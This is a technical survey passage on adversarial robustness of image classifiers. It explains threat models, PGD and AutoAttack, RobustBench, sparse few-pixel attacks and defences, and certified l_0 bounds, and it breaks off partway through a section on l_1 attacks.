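# Threat models beyond l_p balls: sparse changes, patches, several norms, optimised corruptions and unseen perturbations

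## What is a threat model, and what do l_p balls leave out?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. In the standard case, an image classifier (a model that sorts images into a fixed list of classes) labels a photograph correctly until an attacker adds a pattern too faint to see. Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker may do, since an attacker who may replace the whole picture always succeeds. A threat model states what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want.

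Most of the work lies in the first part, the changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark to which this section returns, give the usual formal version. Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers, and y its correct label. The classifier computes a score f_c(x) for every class c and outputs the class with the highest score. Let Δ be the set of changes that the threat model allows. Then a change δ is a successful attack if

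argmax over c of f_c(x + δ) ≠ y, and δ ∈ Δ.

In words, the change δ is allowed and the top-scoring class for x + δ is wrong. The images x + δ for all allowed δ form the perturbation set of x. The definition makes sense only if y is still the correct label for every image in that set, since otherwise a changed prediction might be correct. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, so a single successful δ is enough for an image to count as an error.

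### Measuring the size of a change

Most researchers have defined Δ by size. They pick a norm, which measures how big a change is, and a budget ε, which is the largest size they allow. The images within this budget form a ball around the original image. The norm is usually an l_p norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. As p grows without limit, this approaches the largest absolute value, which is the l_infinity norm. The l_0 "norm" counts the nonzero entries and is not strictly a norm, despite its name.

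If a change to four pixel values raises the first by 3 and lowers the third by 4, then δ = (3, 0, −4, 0).

| Norm | Rule | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | count the entries that changed | 2 |
| l_1 | add up the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| l_2 | ordinary length | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| l_infinity | largest single change | 4 |

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The standard budgets are 8/255 in l_infinity and 0.5 in l_2. An attacker with the l_2 budget can change a single number by 0.5, about 16 times what the l_infinity budget permits. An attacker with the l_infinity budget can change all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 at once, a change with an l_2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l_2 budget. Neither ball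 contains the other, so resistance to one kind of attack does not imply resistance to the other.

### Searching the ball, and training against the search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the attack and the defence on which much later work builds. The attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker can see inside the model and compute its gradients. (A black-box attacker sees only the outputs.) For an l_infinity budget it goes like this:

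1. Start from a random point inside the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The loss is a number that rises as the model gives the correct class less probability, and the gradient shows which way to push each pixel value to raise it.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Project, which means pulling any value that has left the ball back to its edge.
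5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a step size of 2 and seven rounds. A pixel value of 100 might then rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108, where projection would stop it from rising further. Projection is the step that depends on the shape of the set. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that projection onto l_2 and l_infinity balls can be computed directly with an exact formula. Other sets may have no such formula.

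Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. In ordinary training, one adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss small. Here one makes the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the maximum over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current model, then updates the model on the attacked images with their original labels. The strength of the inner attack matters a good deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at large budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness against PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training.

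### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The 45.8% is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. Weaker attacks left the same network with higher accuracy, 56.1% for a one-step attack and 50.0% for seven-step PGD. Any attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on images where it failed. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the prediction on a given image, so the share of images with both a correct prediction and a certificate is a lower bound. Suppose an attack breaks 450 of 1,000 test images and a certificate covers 300 others. Robust accuracy is then between 30% and 55%. Computing it exactly is generally infeasible, and Croce and colleagues note that for l_p balls the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. They also note that certified lower bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models that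 weren't trained for certification, so their benchmark reports only upper bounds.

An upper bound can be very loose, and one well-known reason is gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes this as the case where a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples. The examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck before reaching them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box security without certificates, and found that seven relied on some form of this effect. They identified three causes: gradients that are missing or wrong, due to non-differentiable operations or numerical instability, for example; gradients that depend on randomness at test time; and gradients that vanish or explode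 in very deep computations.

Croce and Hein show that PGD can fail even when a defence uses no trickery. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. They found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD achieved almost nothing against it, but worked much better once they divided the scores by a constant.

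Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks that the user does not have to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one using the ordinary loss and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The step size starts at twice the budget, and whenever progress stalls, the attack halves it and restarts from the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search, so it does not depend on the quality of the gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack in all but two cases found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

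AutoAttack is still only an attack, so a stronger one may lower a model's robust accuracy further. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one model, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one and reduced it to 7.4%. This black-box attack had already done better than the white-box ones, which should not happen when gradients are informative and so suggested a problem with the evaluation. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond the gradient-based attacks.

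### RobustBench and its four candidates

By 2020 there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples and no easy way to tell which defences worked. RobustBench tried to fix this with public leaderboards for three threat models: l_infinity, l_2, and common corruptions such as fog, noise and blur. It uses AutoAttack to measure robustness for the two norms. For corruptions, it reports accuracy averaged over corruption types and severities, with no attacker involved.

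To keep the figures comparable, Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions. First, a model's gradients must in general be non-zero, because zero gradients disable the strongest attacks and leave only weaker black-box attacks or attacks built by hand for that model. Second, its computation must contain no randomness, which makes gradient estimates noisy and can change the output for the same image between runs, so that even the meaning of robust accuracy changes. Third, the model must not run an optimisation loop while it classifies, because passing gradients back through such a loop is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation. These conditions exclude some defences that might be good; randomness, for instance, can help in deriving certificates. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift the conditions once reliable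 standard tests exist.

They also warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use, because l_p and corruption robustness may not represent all realistic threats. For example, if the left half of a CIFAR-sized image is black and the right half is white, hardly anyone would notice the image shifting one pixel to the right. But the shift turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black, which changes 96 numbers by the full 1.0. In l_infinity, the shift has size 1, about 32 times the usual budget. In l_2, it has size √96, or about 9.8, which is roughly 20 times the usual budget.

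Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem. An attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, as Mądry and colleagues observe, and no classifier can be expected to label that. An l_infinity ball large enough to include the one-pixel shift contains every possible image. Robustness inside the ball also does not reliably extend to harmless-looking changes outside it. On the package page for RobustBench, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under the heaviest setting of artificial fog. The ordinary model gets 74.4% right, while three models with l_infinity training get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training does help on average over all the corruptions, but a user who had picked a model by its l_infinity score could not have known from that score that it would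 do badly in fog.

Croce and colleagues named four candidates for future leaderboards:

- sparse changes, where the attacker alters only a few pixels (an l_0 or l_1 budget) or fills one patch of the image with anything at all;
- several l_p norms at once;
- common corruptions whose settings an attacker optimises to cause errors;
- a broad set of perturbations that the model did not meet in training.

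The leaderboards have adopted none of these candidates. In release 1.1.1 of the RobustBench package, whose tables include models from 2024, submitters still have to choose between l_infinity, l_2 and corruptions. The only new test, from May 2022, is a set of corruptions that uses the three-dimensional geometry of a scene to look more realistic. Like the older corruption test, it has no attacker, and the ranking still uses the older test. Robust accuracy under l_infinity attacks has kept rising, to 73.7% for the best CIFAR-10 model in those tables. A separate project, MultiRobustBench, addresses the second candidate and part of the fourth. It ranks CIFAR-10 models on nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The attacks include l_1, l_2, l_infinity, elastic distortion and recolouring.

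Three questions apply to any threat model meant to replace or supplement small l_p balls. First, do the allowed changes preserve the label? If some of them turn a cat into something else or make it unrecognisable, we learn little about the model from its errors on them. Second, can the set be searched well? PGD relies on useful gradients and a projection that is fast to compute, and where either is missing, high robust accuracy may reflect a poor search. Third, do the changes resemble something an attacker could do? An attacker who can edit an image file may be able to change every pixel, but one who can only tape a printed pattern to an object cannot. Small l_infinity balls do well on the first two questions, which is probably much of the reason they are popular, but they look weakest on the third.

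## What happens when an attacker may change only a few pixels?

An attacker with a pixel budget of k may change any k pixels of an image, each to any colour. An l_infinity attacker may instead change every pixel, but only slightly. The usual test on CIFAR-10 allows changes to 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, or about 2%. The changed pixels show up as bright specks, but a person can normally still tell what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same.

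Whether such an attack is feasible depends on the setting. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) mentions broken pixels on an LED screen and stickers on road signs, although a sticker covers a connected area and so is closer to an adversarial patch. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives malware detection and text as examples where the input limits the attacker to changing a few features.

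### Counting pixels or counting colour values

In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways to count changes to an image. Element-wise counting treats each colour value as a unit, pixel-wise counting treats a pixel's three values as one unit, and group-wise counting uses blocks of neighbouring pixels. If an attacker turns one black pixel white, the element-wise count is 3 and the pixel-wise count is 1. A budget of k pixels therefore allows changes to up to 3k colour values, including every change that a budget of k colour values allows.

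For the same k, an attack can be much stronger when k counts pixels than when it counts colour values. Croce and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with the same method and k = 24. When k counted pixels, the error rate was 85.7% for a model trained against l_2 attacks and 81.0% for one trained against l_1 attacks. When k counted colour values, the rates fell to 63.4% and 38.3%. An l_0 result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two was counted. The figures below count pixels unless otherwise noted.

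### Why the search is hard

With k = 20 there are about 5.5 × 10^41 ways to choose the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Even if each chosen pixel may take only the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off, the count is multiplied by 8^20, or about 10^18. An attack can't try every combination, so it needs something to guide its search.

For l_infinity attacks the guide is the gradient. It works less well here, partly because the allowed set isn't convex: the midpoint between two allowed changes need not be allowed. Take k = 1. The attacker may change only the top left pixel, or only the bottom right one, but the average of these two changes alters both pixels. So an attack cannot slide gradually from one choice of pixels to another, because everything in between breaks the budget. (The l_1 ball is the closest convex set, but changes inside it need not be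 sparse.)

The size of each change also makes gradients less reliable. A gradient describes the effect of changing a pixel by a tiny amount, but here the attacker may change it from black to white. A PGD step that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 has a squared l_2 length of about 0.19, while turning a single pixel from black to white has a squared length of 3. Over that distance the slope can flatten or reverse, so changing a pixel that looked promising may help the model instead of the attacker.

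### The main attacks

Heshmati and colleagues describe early attacks that change only a few pixels. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, ranks the input's elements by their effect on the output and alters the most influential ones. The one-pixel attack used an evolutionary algorithm to show that changing a single pixel can fool a network. SparseFool approximates the model's decision boundary as flat and uses the l_1 norm to keep the number of changes low.

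PGD_0 is the most direct adaptation of PGD. It takes a gradient step on all the pixels, keeps the k largest changes and resets the other pixels to their original colours. This projection takes little compute, but Zhong and Liu note that the attack is very likely to get trapped in a local maximum. A plausible reason is that pixels that have already changed a lot keep being selected over those that have only begun to change, so the set of k pixels becomes fixed early.

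Croce and colleagues dropped the gradient altogether. Their black-box attack, Sparse-RS (for "random search"), goes like this:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them to their original colours, and recolour an equal number of fresh pixels at random.
3. Run the model on the new image and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A negative margin means that the attack has succeeded.
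4. If the margin has fallen, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

Sparse-RS was tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a size of 224 × 224 pixels. By changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of each image, with at most 10,000 queries per image, it drove the error of an undefended network to 98.2%. PGD_0 reached only 87.0%, even though it could use the gradient. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image that the network had originally classified correctly, with a median of 25 queries.

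Blind search can be this fast because it doesn't have to find the best pixels, only good ones. For a linear model with d binary features, Croce and colleagues prove a bound on how long Sparse-RS takes to find k features out of the m most useful, if it swaps one at a time. The expected number of queries is below

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

An ImageNet picture has d = 150,528 colour values. With k = 50 and m = 50,000, the bound is about 890 queries, whereas estimating every feature's weight would take on the order of 150,000. The theorem does not carry over directly to neural networks, but it holds approximately in a small enough neighbourhood of an image.

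Random search also helps when gradients take too much computation to obtain. Two classifiers of handwritten digits, ABS and Binary ABS, run an optimisation loop for every prediction, so earlier work had tested them only with black-box attacks. When allowed to change 12 pixels, the earlier attack produced error rates of 31% on ABS and 23% on Binary ABS. Sparse-RS raised these to 55% and 51% on 100 test images.

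Zhong and Liu's attack, sparse-PGD, uses the gradient again but splits the change into a table of colour changes for all pixels and a table of scores, one per pixel. The k pixels with the highest scores form a mask, and the attack applies the colour changes only inside the mask. At each step it moves the colours along the sign of their gradient, as l_infinity PGD does, and moves the scores along a gradient of their own. The scores are continuous, so a pixel's score can rise over many steps until it replaces another pixel in the mask. But small changes in the scores usually leave the mask unchanged, so the search can stall. If the mask stays the same for three consecutive steps and the model still classifies the image correctly, the attack resets the scores to random values.

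Sparse-PGD has two versions. The projected version updates the colours of only the pixels inside the mask, which matches the model's input. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels, in proportion to their scores, and so explores more widely. Each version took about 45 minutes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 59 minutes for Sparse-RS and 750 for PGD_0.

PGD_0, Sparse-RS and sparse-PGD take k as given. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for the smallest number of changed colour values that fools the model. This count has no useful gradient, because a tiny change and a large one both count as 1. σ-zero therefore counts each colour value as x²/(x² + σ), where x is the change to that value and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the gradient can push small changes towards zero. It rarely pushes them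 all the way, so σ-zero deletes every change below a threshold after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image fools the model and falls while it does not.

Against the most robust CIFAR-10 model tested, the σ-zero attack needed to change a median of 32 of an image's 3,072 colour values, compared with 52 for the best of the fast earlier attacks. A slower attack needed to change only 34, but it took 5.3 seconds per image, compared with 0.4 for σ-zero, and had to start from an image that already fooled the model.

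### The ensemble and its results

No single attack is best on every model, so Zhong and Liu combined three into sparse-AutoAttack, modelled on the AutoAttack ensemble for l_infinity and l_2. It runs unprojected sparse-PGD, then projected sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS. Each runs for up to 10,000 iterations, and only on images the model has classified correctly so far. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, in percentages, with a budget of 20 pixels. The attack columns show robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

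| How the model was trained | Clean accuracy | PGD_0 | Sparse-RS | sparse-PGD (stronger version) | sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| against l_infinity attacks | 92.4 | 26.9 | 6.7 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| against l_2 attacks | 91.8 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 14.1 |
| against l_1 attacks | 80.7 | 39.8 | 25.0 | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| against PGD_0, with TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 4.9 | 27.3 | 4.5 |
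| against sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5 | 78.0 | 36.2 | 75.3 | 36.2 |
| against sparse-PGD, with TRADES (sTRADES) | 89.8 | 86.1 | 61.8 | 81.7 | 61.7 |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack. Training against l_infinity attacks gives almost no protection here, as expected from the different shapes of the two sets. The fifth row shows that weak attacks can overstate robustness. A model trained against PGD_0 keeps 61.1% accuracy when PGD_0 attacks it, but 4.5% when the ensemble does.

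These attacks all need access to the model, or at least to its scores. An attacker with neither can build the change on their own model and hope it also fools the target. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on ImageNet, allowing changes to a tenth of the pixels. Changes from PGD_0 and sparse-PGD fooled the network they were built on at least 99.95% of the time. They fooled five other convolutional networks at most 20.27% of the time on average, and five transformers at most 6.93%. Sparse-PGD's changes transferred more often, between 40% and 57% of the time, in Zhong and Liu's test with two undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

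Some attackers train a generator network to produce changes that are meant to transfer. Song and Jung show that how one enforces the pixel limit affects which method looks better. Two existing generators, GPG and TSAA, beat the gradient attacks when the limit of about 10% applied only on average, which allowed more pixels to change in difficult images. More than 60% of the generators' changes exceeded 10%. When the limit applied to each image, GPG and TSAA succeeded 7.95% and 6.41% of the time, behind PGD_0 at 12.82% and unprojected sparse-PGD at 13.60%.

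### Gradient-guided Random Search

In the table, sparse-PGD is the stronger attack on some models and Sparse-RS on others, sometimes by a wide margin. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) offers an explanation and a single attack to replace the ensemble. It treats every few-pixel attack as a local search with a proposal rule, which generates new pixels and colours, and an acceptance rule, which determines whether to keep them. Sparse-RS proposes changes at random and accepts them only if the loss improves. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts them all, even if the new image fools the model less than the old one did.

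How far can one trust the gradient for a full pixel change? Let m be the margin, g_i the gradient of the margin with respect to the colour values of pixel i, and v the change to that pixel. Let C be the number of colour channels, which is 3 here, and let λ_i be a limit on how fast g_i can change as the pixel's colour changes. Then

|Δm − ⟨g_i, v⟩| ≤ λ_i C / 2,

where Δm is the true change in the margin and ⟨g_i, v⟩ is the change that the gradient predicts. The proof is short. After a fraction t of the move, the gradient has drifted by at most λ_i t‖v‖. Over the whole move the error adds up to at most λ_i‖v‖²/2, and ‖v‖² cannot exceed C because no colour value changes by more than 1. In a very small step, ‖v‖² almost vanishes and takes the error with it. In a full pixel change the error can be as large as the local curvature, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if the predicted gain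 exceeds λ_i C/2.

In the worst case, the gradient gives no information about which pixels help, and the acceptance rule then matters a great deal. For example, an image might have 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful, and an attack might change 20 pixels at a time and succeed once 10 of the 20 are helpful. If the attack accepts every proposal, it is in effect guessing afresh each time. The chance that a guess succeeds is at most the number of ways to pick 10 pixels out of 20, times (50/1,024)^10, which is 184,756 × 7.7 × 10^−14, or about one in 7 × 10^7.

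An attack that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements can collect helpful pixels one by one. Suppose none of its 20 pixels is helpful at the start, and 50 of the 1,004 others would be. It needs about 20 tries to gain the first helpful pixel, since it may discard any of its 20. The tenth takes about 45 tries because fewer of the possible swaps are improvements by then. Gaining all ten takes about 300 tries on average. The calculation assumes that the effects of separate pixels add up, and real models come close to this. The summed effects of adding one pixel and removing another had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of doing both.

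The bound contains λ_i, which the paper does not estimate. Instead it compares the gradient's predictions with the true changes in margin, at points that a search actually visits, on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet models. These measurements lead to five rules:

1. **Accept a move only if the true loss improves.** The gradient is poor at predicting how large an effect will be. For added pixels, the correlation between predicted and true changes was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on ImageNet.
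2. **Follow the gradient loosely when choosing pixels to add.** The attack converts each pixel's predicted gain to a standard score z and draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T = 4. A pixel two standard deviations above average is then 1.6 times as likely to come up as an average one. With T = 1 it would be 7.4 times as likely, which is too much trust, because the top of the ranking can be badly wrong. On two robust ImageNet models, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08, and in fact they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.
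3. **Follow it more closely when choosing pixels to remove.** Here T = 1. A changed pixel is already having its effect, which makes its contribution easier to judge. On four robust ImageNet models the rank correlation with the truth was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions.
4. **Choose a new pixel's colour from the gradient's signs.** Each channel goes fully on or fully off, whichever should lower the margin. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models this picked the best of the eight extreme colours 26% to 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The attack then leaves the colour alone and spends its remaining steps on swaps.
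5. **Do not propose a pixel twice before a move succeeds.** The gradient stays the same until then, so without this rule the attack would keep trying the same few pixels.

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) combines the rules. Like Sparse-RS, it starts from k random pixels. At each step it removes some pixels by rule 3, adds as many by rule 2, colours them by rule 4, and runs one forward and one backward pass through the model. It keeps the new image only if the margin has fallen. It swaps 80% of the pixels at first, then progressively fewer.

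The main comparison covers 12 CIFAR-10 models, one of them at two budgets, and 5 ImageNet models at 50 pixels, for 18 settings in total. On 17 of these, GRS was at least as strong as the best single attack in sparse-AutoAttack, and it either beat the whole ensemble or came within one percentage point of it. GRS was statistically significantly stronger than the ensemble on 8 settings and significantly weaker on one, where it left 6.4% of images unbroken and the ensemble left 4.7%. Across the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed.

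GRS also needs less compute. If a forward pass counts as one unit and a backward pass as two, 10,000 steps of GRS use 30,000 units per image, and the ensemble can use up to 70,000. On one GPU, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the ensemble's three members, each run on all the images, took 527 to 699 seconds.

σ-zero did much worse on the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, where it left 19% to 37% of images unbroken. The comparison is hard on it, since it minimises the number of colour values and has no pixel budget to aim for. On two of the ImageNet models it was level with GRS.

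On the two models that Zhong and Liu trained against sparse-PGD, sparse-PGD fails to break 75% to 84% of images, while Sparse-RS, which has no access to the gradient, fails to break 35% to 61%. The gradient is misleading on these models. Its ranking of pixels to add has a correlation of −0.24 with their true effect on one model and −0.17 on the other, so the pixels it ranks highest tend to be worse than average, but sparse-PGD still accepts the resulting moves.

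Zhong and Liu had classified this as gradient masking and attributed it to the non-convex set, because projecting onto that set often turns the updates away from the gradient's direction. An experiment in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggests that how the attack accepts candidates is a bigger cause. On the sTRADES model, GRS fails to break 58.0% of images, while a version that accepts every candidate fails on 87.2%. Across the models tested, removing the acceptance rule weakened the attack far more than any other change.

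On the sTRADES model, GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points even though none of the measurements for single moves favours using the gradient. This result has no explanation yet. GRS needs gradients, so it cannot replace a black-box attack where they are unavailable. On the same model, GRS and the ensemble together leave 56.3%, less than either alone, so the GRS figures are still upper bounds.

### Training against few-pixel attacks

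To train the two models, Zhong and Liu ran 20 steps of sparse-PGD on every batch of images. The attack could change up to 120 pixels in training, compared with 20 in testing. For each batch, they chose at random between the projected and unprojected versions of the attack. They also let the mask stay unchanged for ten steps before a restart, because a restart wastes much of a 20-step attack.

The reported gains are large. sTRADES reached 61.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lost about four points of clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the sAT model kept 61.2% accuracy with 200 changed pixels, while a model trained against PGD_0 kept 1.8%. On traffic signs with 600 changed pixels, the sAT model kept 85.4% and the PGD_0 model 0.0%.

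Other results in the same paper show that some of these figures are much too high. Zhong and Liu also attacked the models with square blocks of pixels. Two 3 × 3 blocks cover at most 18 pixels, so this attack stays within the 20-pixel budget. It lowered the sTRADES model's accuracy to 46.7%, compared with 61.7% under the search over scattered pixels. On ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 blocks cover at most 200 pixels, which is exactly the budget, and they lowered the sAT model's accuracy from 61.2% to 10.0%.

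Zhong and Liu take this as evidence that models are not robust to kinds of change that were absent from their training. That may be partly right, but the blocks lie within the pixel budget, so the results also show that the search failed. For about half of the ImageNet-100 test images, a successful attack existed within the budget and sparse-AutoAttack did not find it. The model's robust accuracy at 200 pixels is at most 10.0%. GRS seems to miss such attacks too, since its 58.0% on the sTRADES model, measured on part of the test set, is also well above 46.7%. Restricting the search to blocks probably succeeds because it leaves far fewer places to look.

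This kind of training is also slow. The CIFAR-10 models took more than five hours each on one GPU, most of it spent on the 20 attack steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried a single step instead. Robust accuracy fell from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES, and from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT. The sAT collapse is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to withstand the weak attack it trains on but not stronger ones.

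In l_infinity training, the usual cause of this collapse is that one-step attacks choose changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether size also explains the collapse in sparse training by scaling the one-step changes down. At full strength, the one-step change raised one collapsed model's accuracy from 77.5% on clean images to 90.4%. At a fifth of the strength, accuracy was still 69.1%, while sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero. No scaling made the one-step attack nearly as effective as the real attacks, which changed quite different pixels. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one-step attack picks bad locations, and that remedies which only adjust the size of the change cannot fix this.

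They also found that the training loss is unusually rough. A tiny update to the model's parameters may shift the worst-case change to a completely different set of pixels, which makes the gradient used for training jump. They bound the jump by a quantity that grows with the distance between the old and new worst-case changes, and this distance can be much larger under a pixel budget than under the standard l_1, l_2 or l_infinity budgets. The measured loss surface was rougher than under those standard budgets even when the attacker could change just one pixel.

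Their cure, Fast-LS-l_0, smooths the loss in two ways. It uses soft labels, so the model learns to match a spread of probabilities, taken from its own predictions, instead of 100% for one class. It also mixes clean and attacked images in the loss:

(1 − α) × loss on the clean image + α × loss on the attacked image, with α between 0 and 1.

A smaller α makes the loss smoother but gives robustness less weight. One-step sAT still collapsed with the mixed loss alone, reaching 2.6% robust accuracy, while soft labels alone raised it to 29.3%. Combining the two and adding random noise to the training images gave 63.0% after 50 minutes of training. With the same additions, 20-step training gave 65.5% after 5 hours and 22 minutes. Clean accuracy was about 82% for both, roughly seven points below plain sTRADES. Robust accuracy was measured using sparse-AutoAttack with scattered pixels, so block attacks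 might lower it considerably. Zhong and colleagues leave such structured changes to future work.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Since even the best attacks miss so much, a lower bound would be valuable. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* cites certified l_0 defences for this purpose, among them Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation. The idea is to classify many copies of an image, each with only a few randomly chosen pixels visible, and to take a vote. An attacker who changes k pixels can affect only those copies that show at least one of them. If e pixels of a 1,024-pixel image are visible in each copy, the share of affected copies is

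Δ = 1 − C(1,024 − k, e) / C(1,024, e),

where C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels out of n. At worst, the attacker moves all the affected votes from the correct class to one rival. The prediction is therefore safe if the correct class leads every other class by more than 2Δ. In practice one estimates the vote from a random sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

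With 50 visible pixels and 5 changed ones, Δ is about 0.22, so a correct prediction is safe if its class gets more than 72% of the votes. With 14 changed pixels, Δ exceeds one half, and even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify the prediction. Certifying even one image against 20 changed pixels, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, requires each copy to show at most 34 pixels, so the model has to recognise the object from about 3% of the picture.

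## Does a limit on total change also give sparse attacks?

An l_1 budget limits the total size of an attacker's changes to an image's colour values. It is often used in place of a limit on the number of changed values because, unlike a pixel budget, it defines a convex set, so an attack can shift gradually from one group of values to another.

The usual l_1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12. No colour value can change by more than 1, so an attacker can change any 12 values by any amount. The same budget also allows a change of 12/3,072, or about 0.004, to all 3,072 values, which is one step on the 0–255 scale. Changing 12 values by 1 each gives an l_2 length of 3.5, about seven times the usual l_2 budget, while the small change to every value has an l_2 length of 0.22 and is well inside the usual l_2 and l_infinity balls.

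Which option works better for the attacker depends on the model, so the budget alone does not make an attack sparse. If the loss rose in a straight line as each value changed, the best attack would push the values with the steepest slopes as far as they can go, which gives a sparse change. But if the steepest slopes are 1.0 and hundreds of others are 0.9, spreading the budget over the others loses only a tenth of the gain. A network's loss also curves, so pushing one value a long way may raise the loss by less and less.

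### Why early l_1 attacks were weak

Adapting PGD to l_1 requires changing both the step and the projection. The steepest step in an l_1 ball changes only the value with the largest gradient, so progress is slow. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) therefore proposed SLIDE, which moves the 1% of values with the largest gradients (about 31 values on CIFAR-10) by equal amounts.

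SLIDE then projects onto the l_1 ball and clips each value to the range from 0 to 1 to keep the image valid. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) showed that projecting and clipping separately wastes budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and a step raises two colour values by 1 each. The first value was 0, but the second was 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1.

1. Projection onto the ball subtracts the same amount from both changes until they add up to 1. This leaves 0.5 and 0.5.
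2. Clipping cuts the second change to 0.1, so the attack has used only 0.6 of its budget.

The nearest point that respects both limits has changes of 0.9 and 0.1, which uses the whole budget. To find it in general, let v_i be the proposed change to value i, ignoring its sign, and r_i the room that the value has in that direction. The exact projection changes value i by

max(0, min(v_i − λ, r_i)),

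where λ is zero if the total is already within the budget, and otherwise the amount that makes the total equal the budget. Finding λ takes essentially the same time as projecting onto the ball alone.

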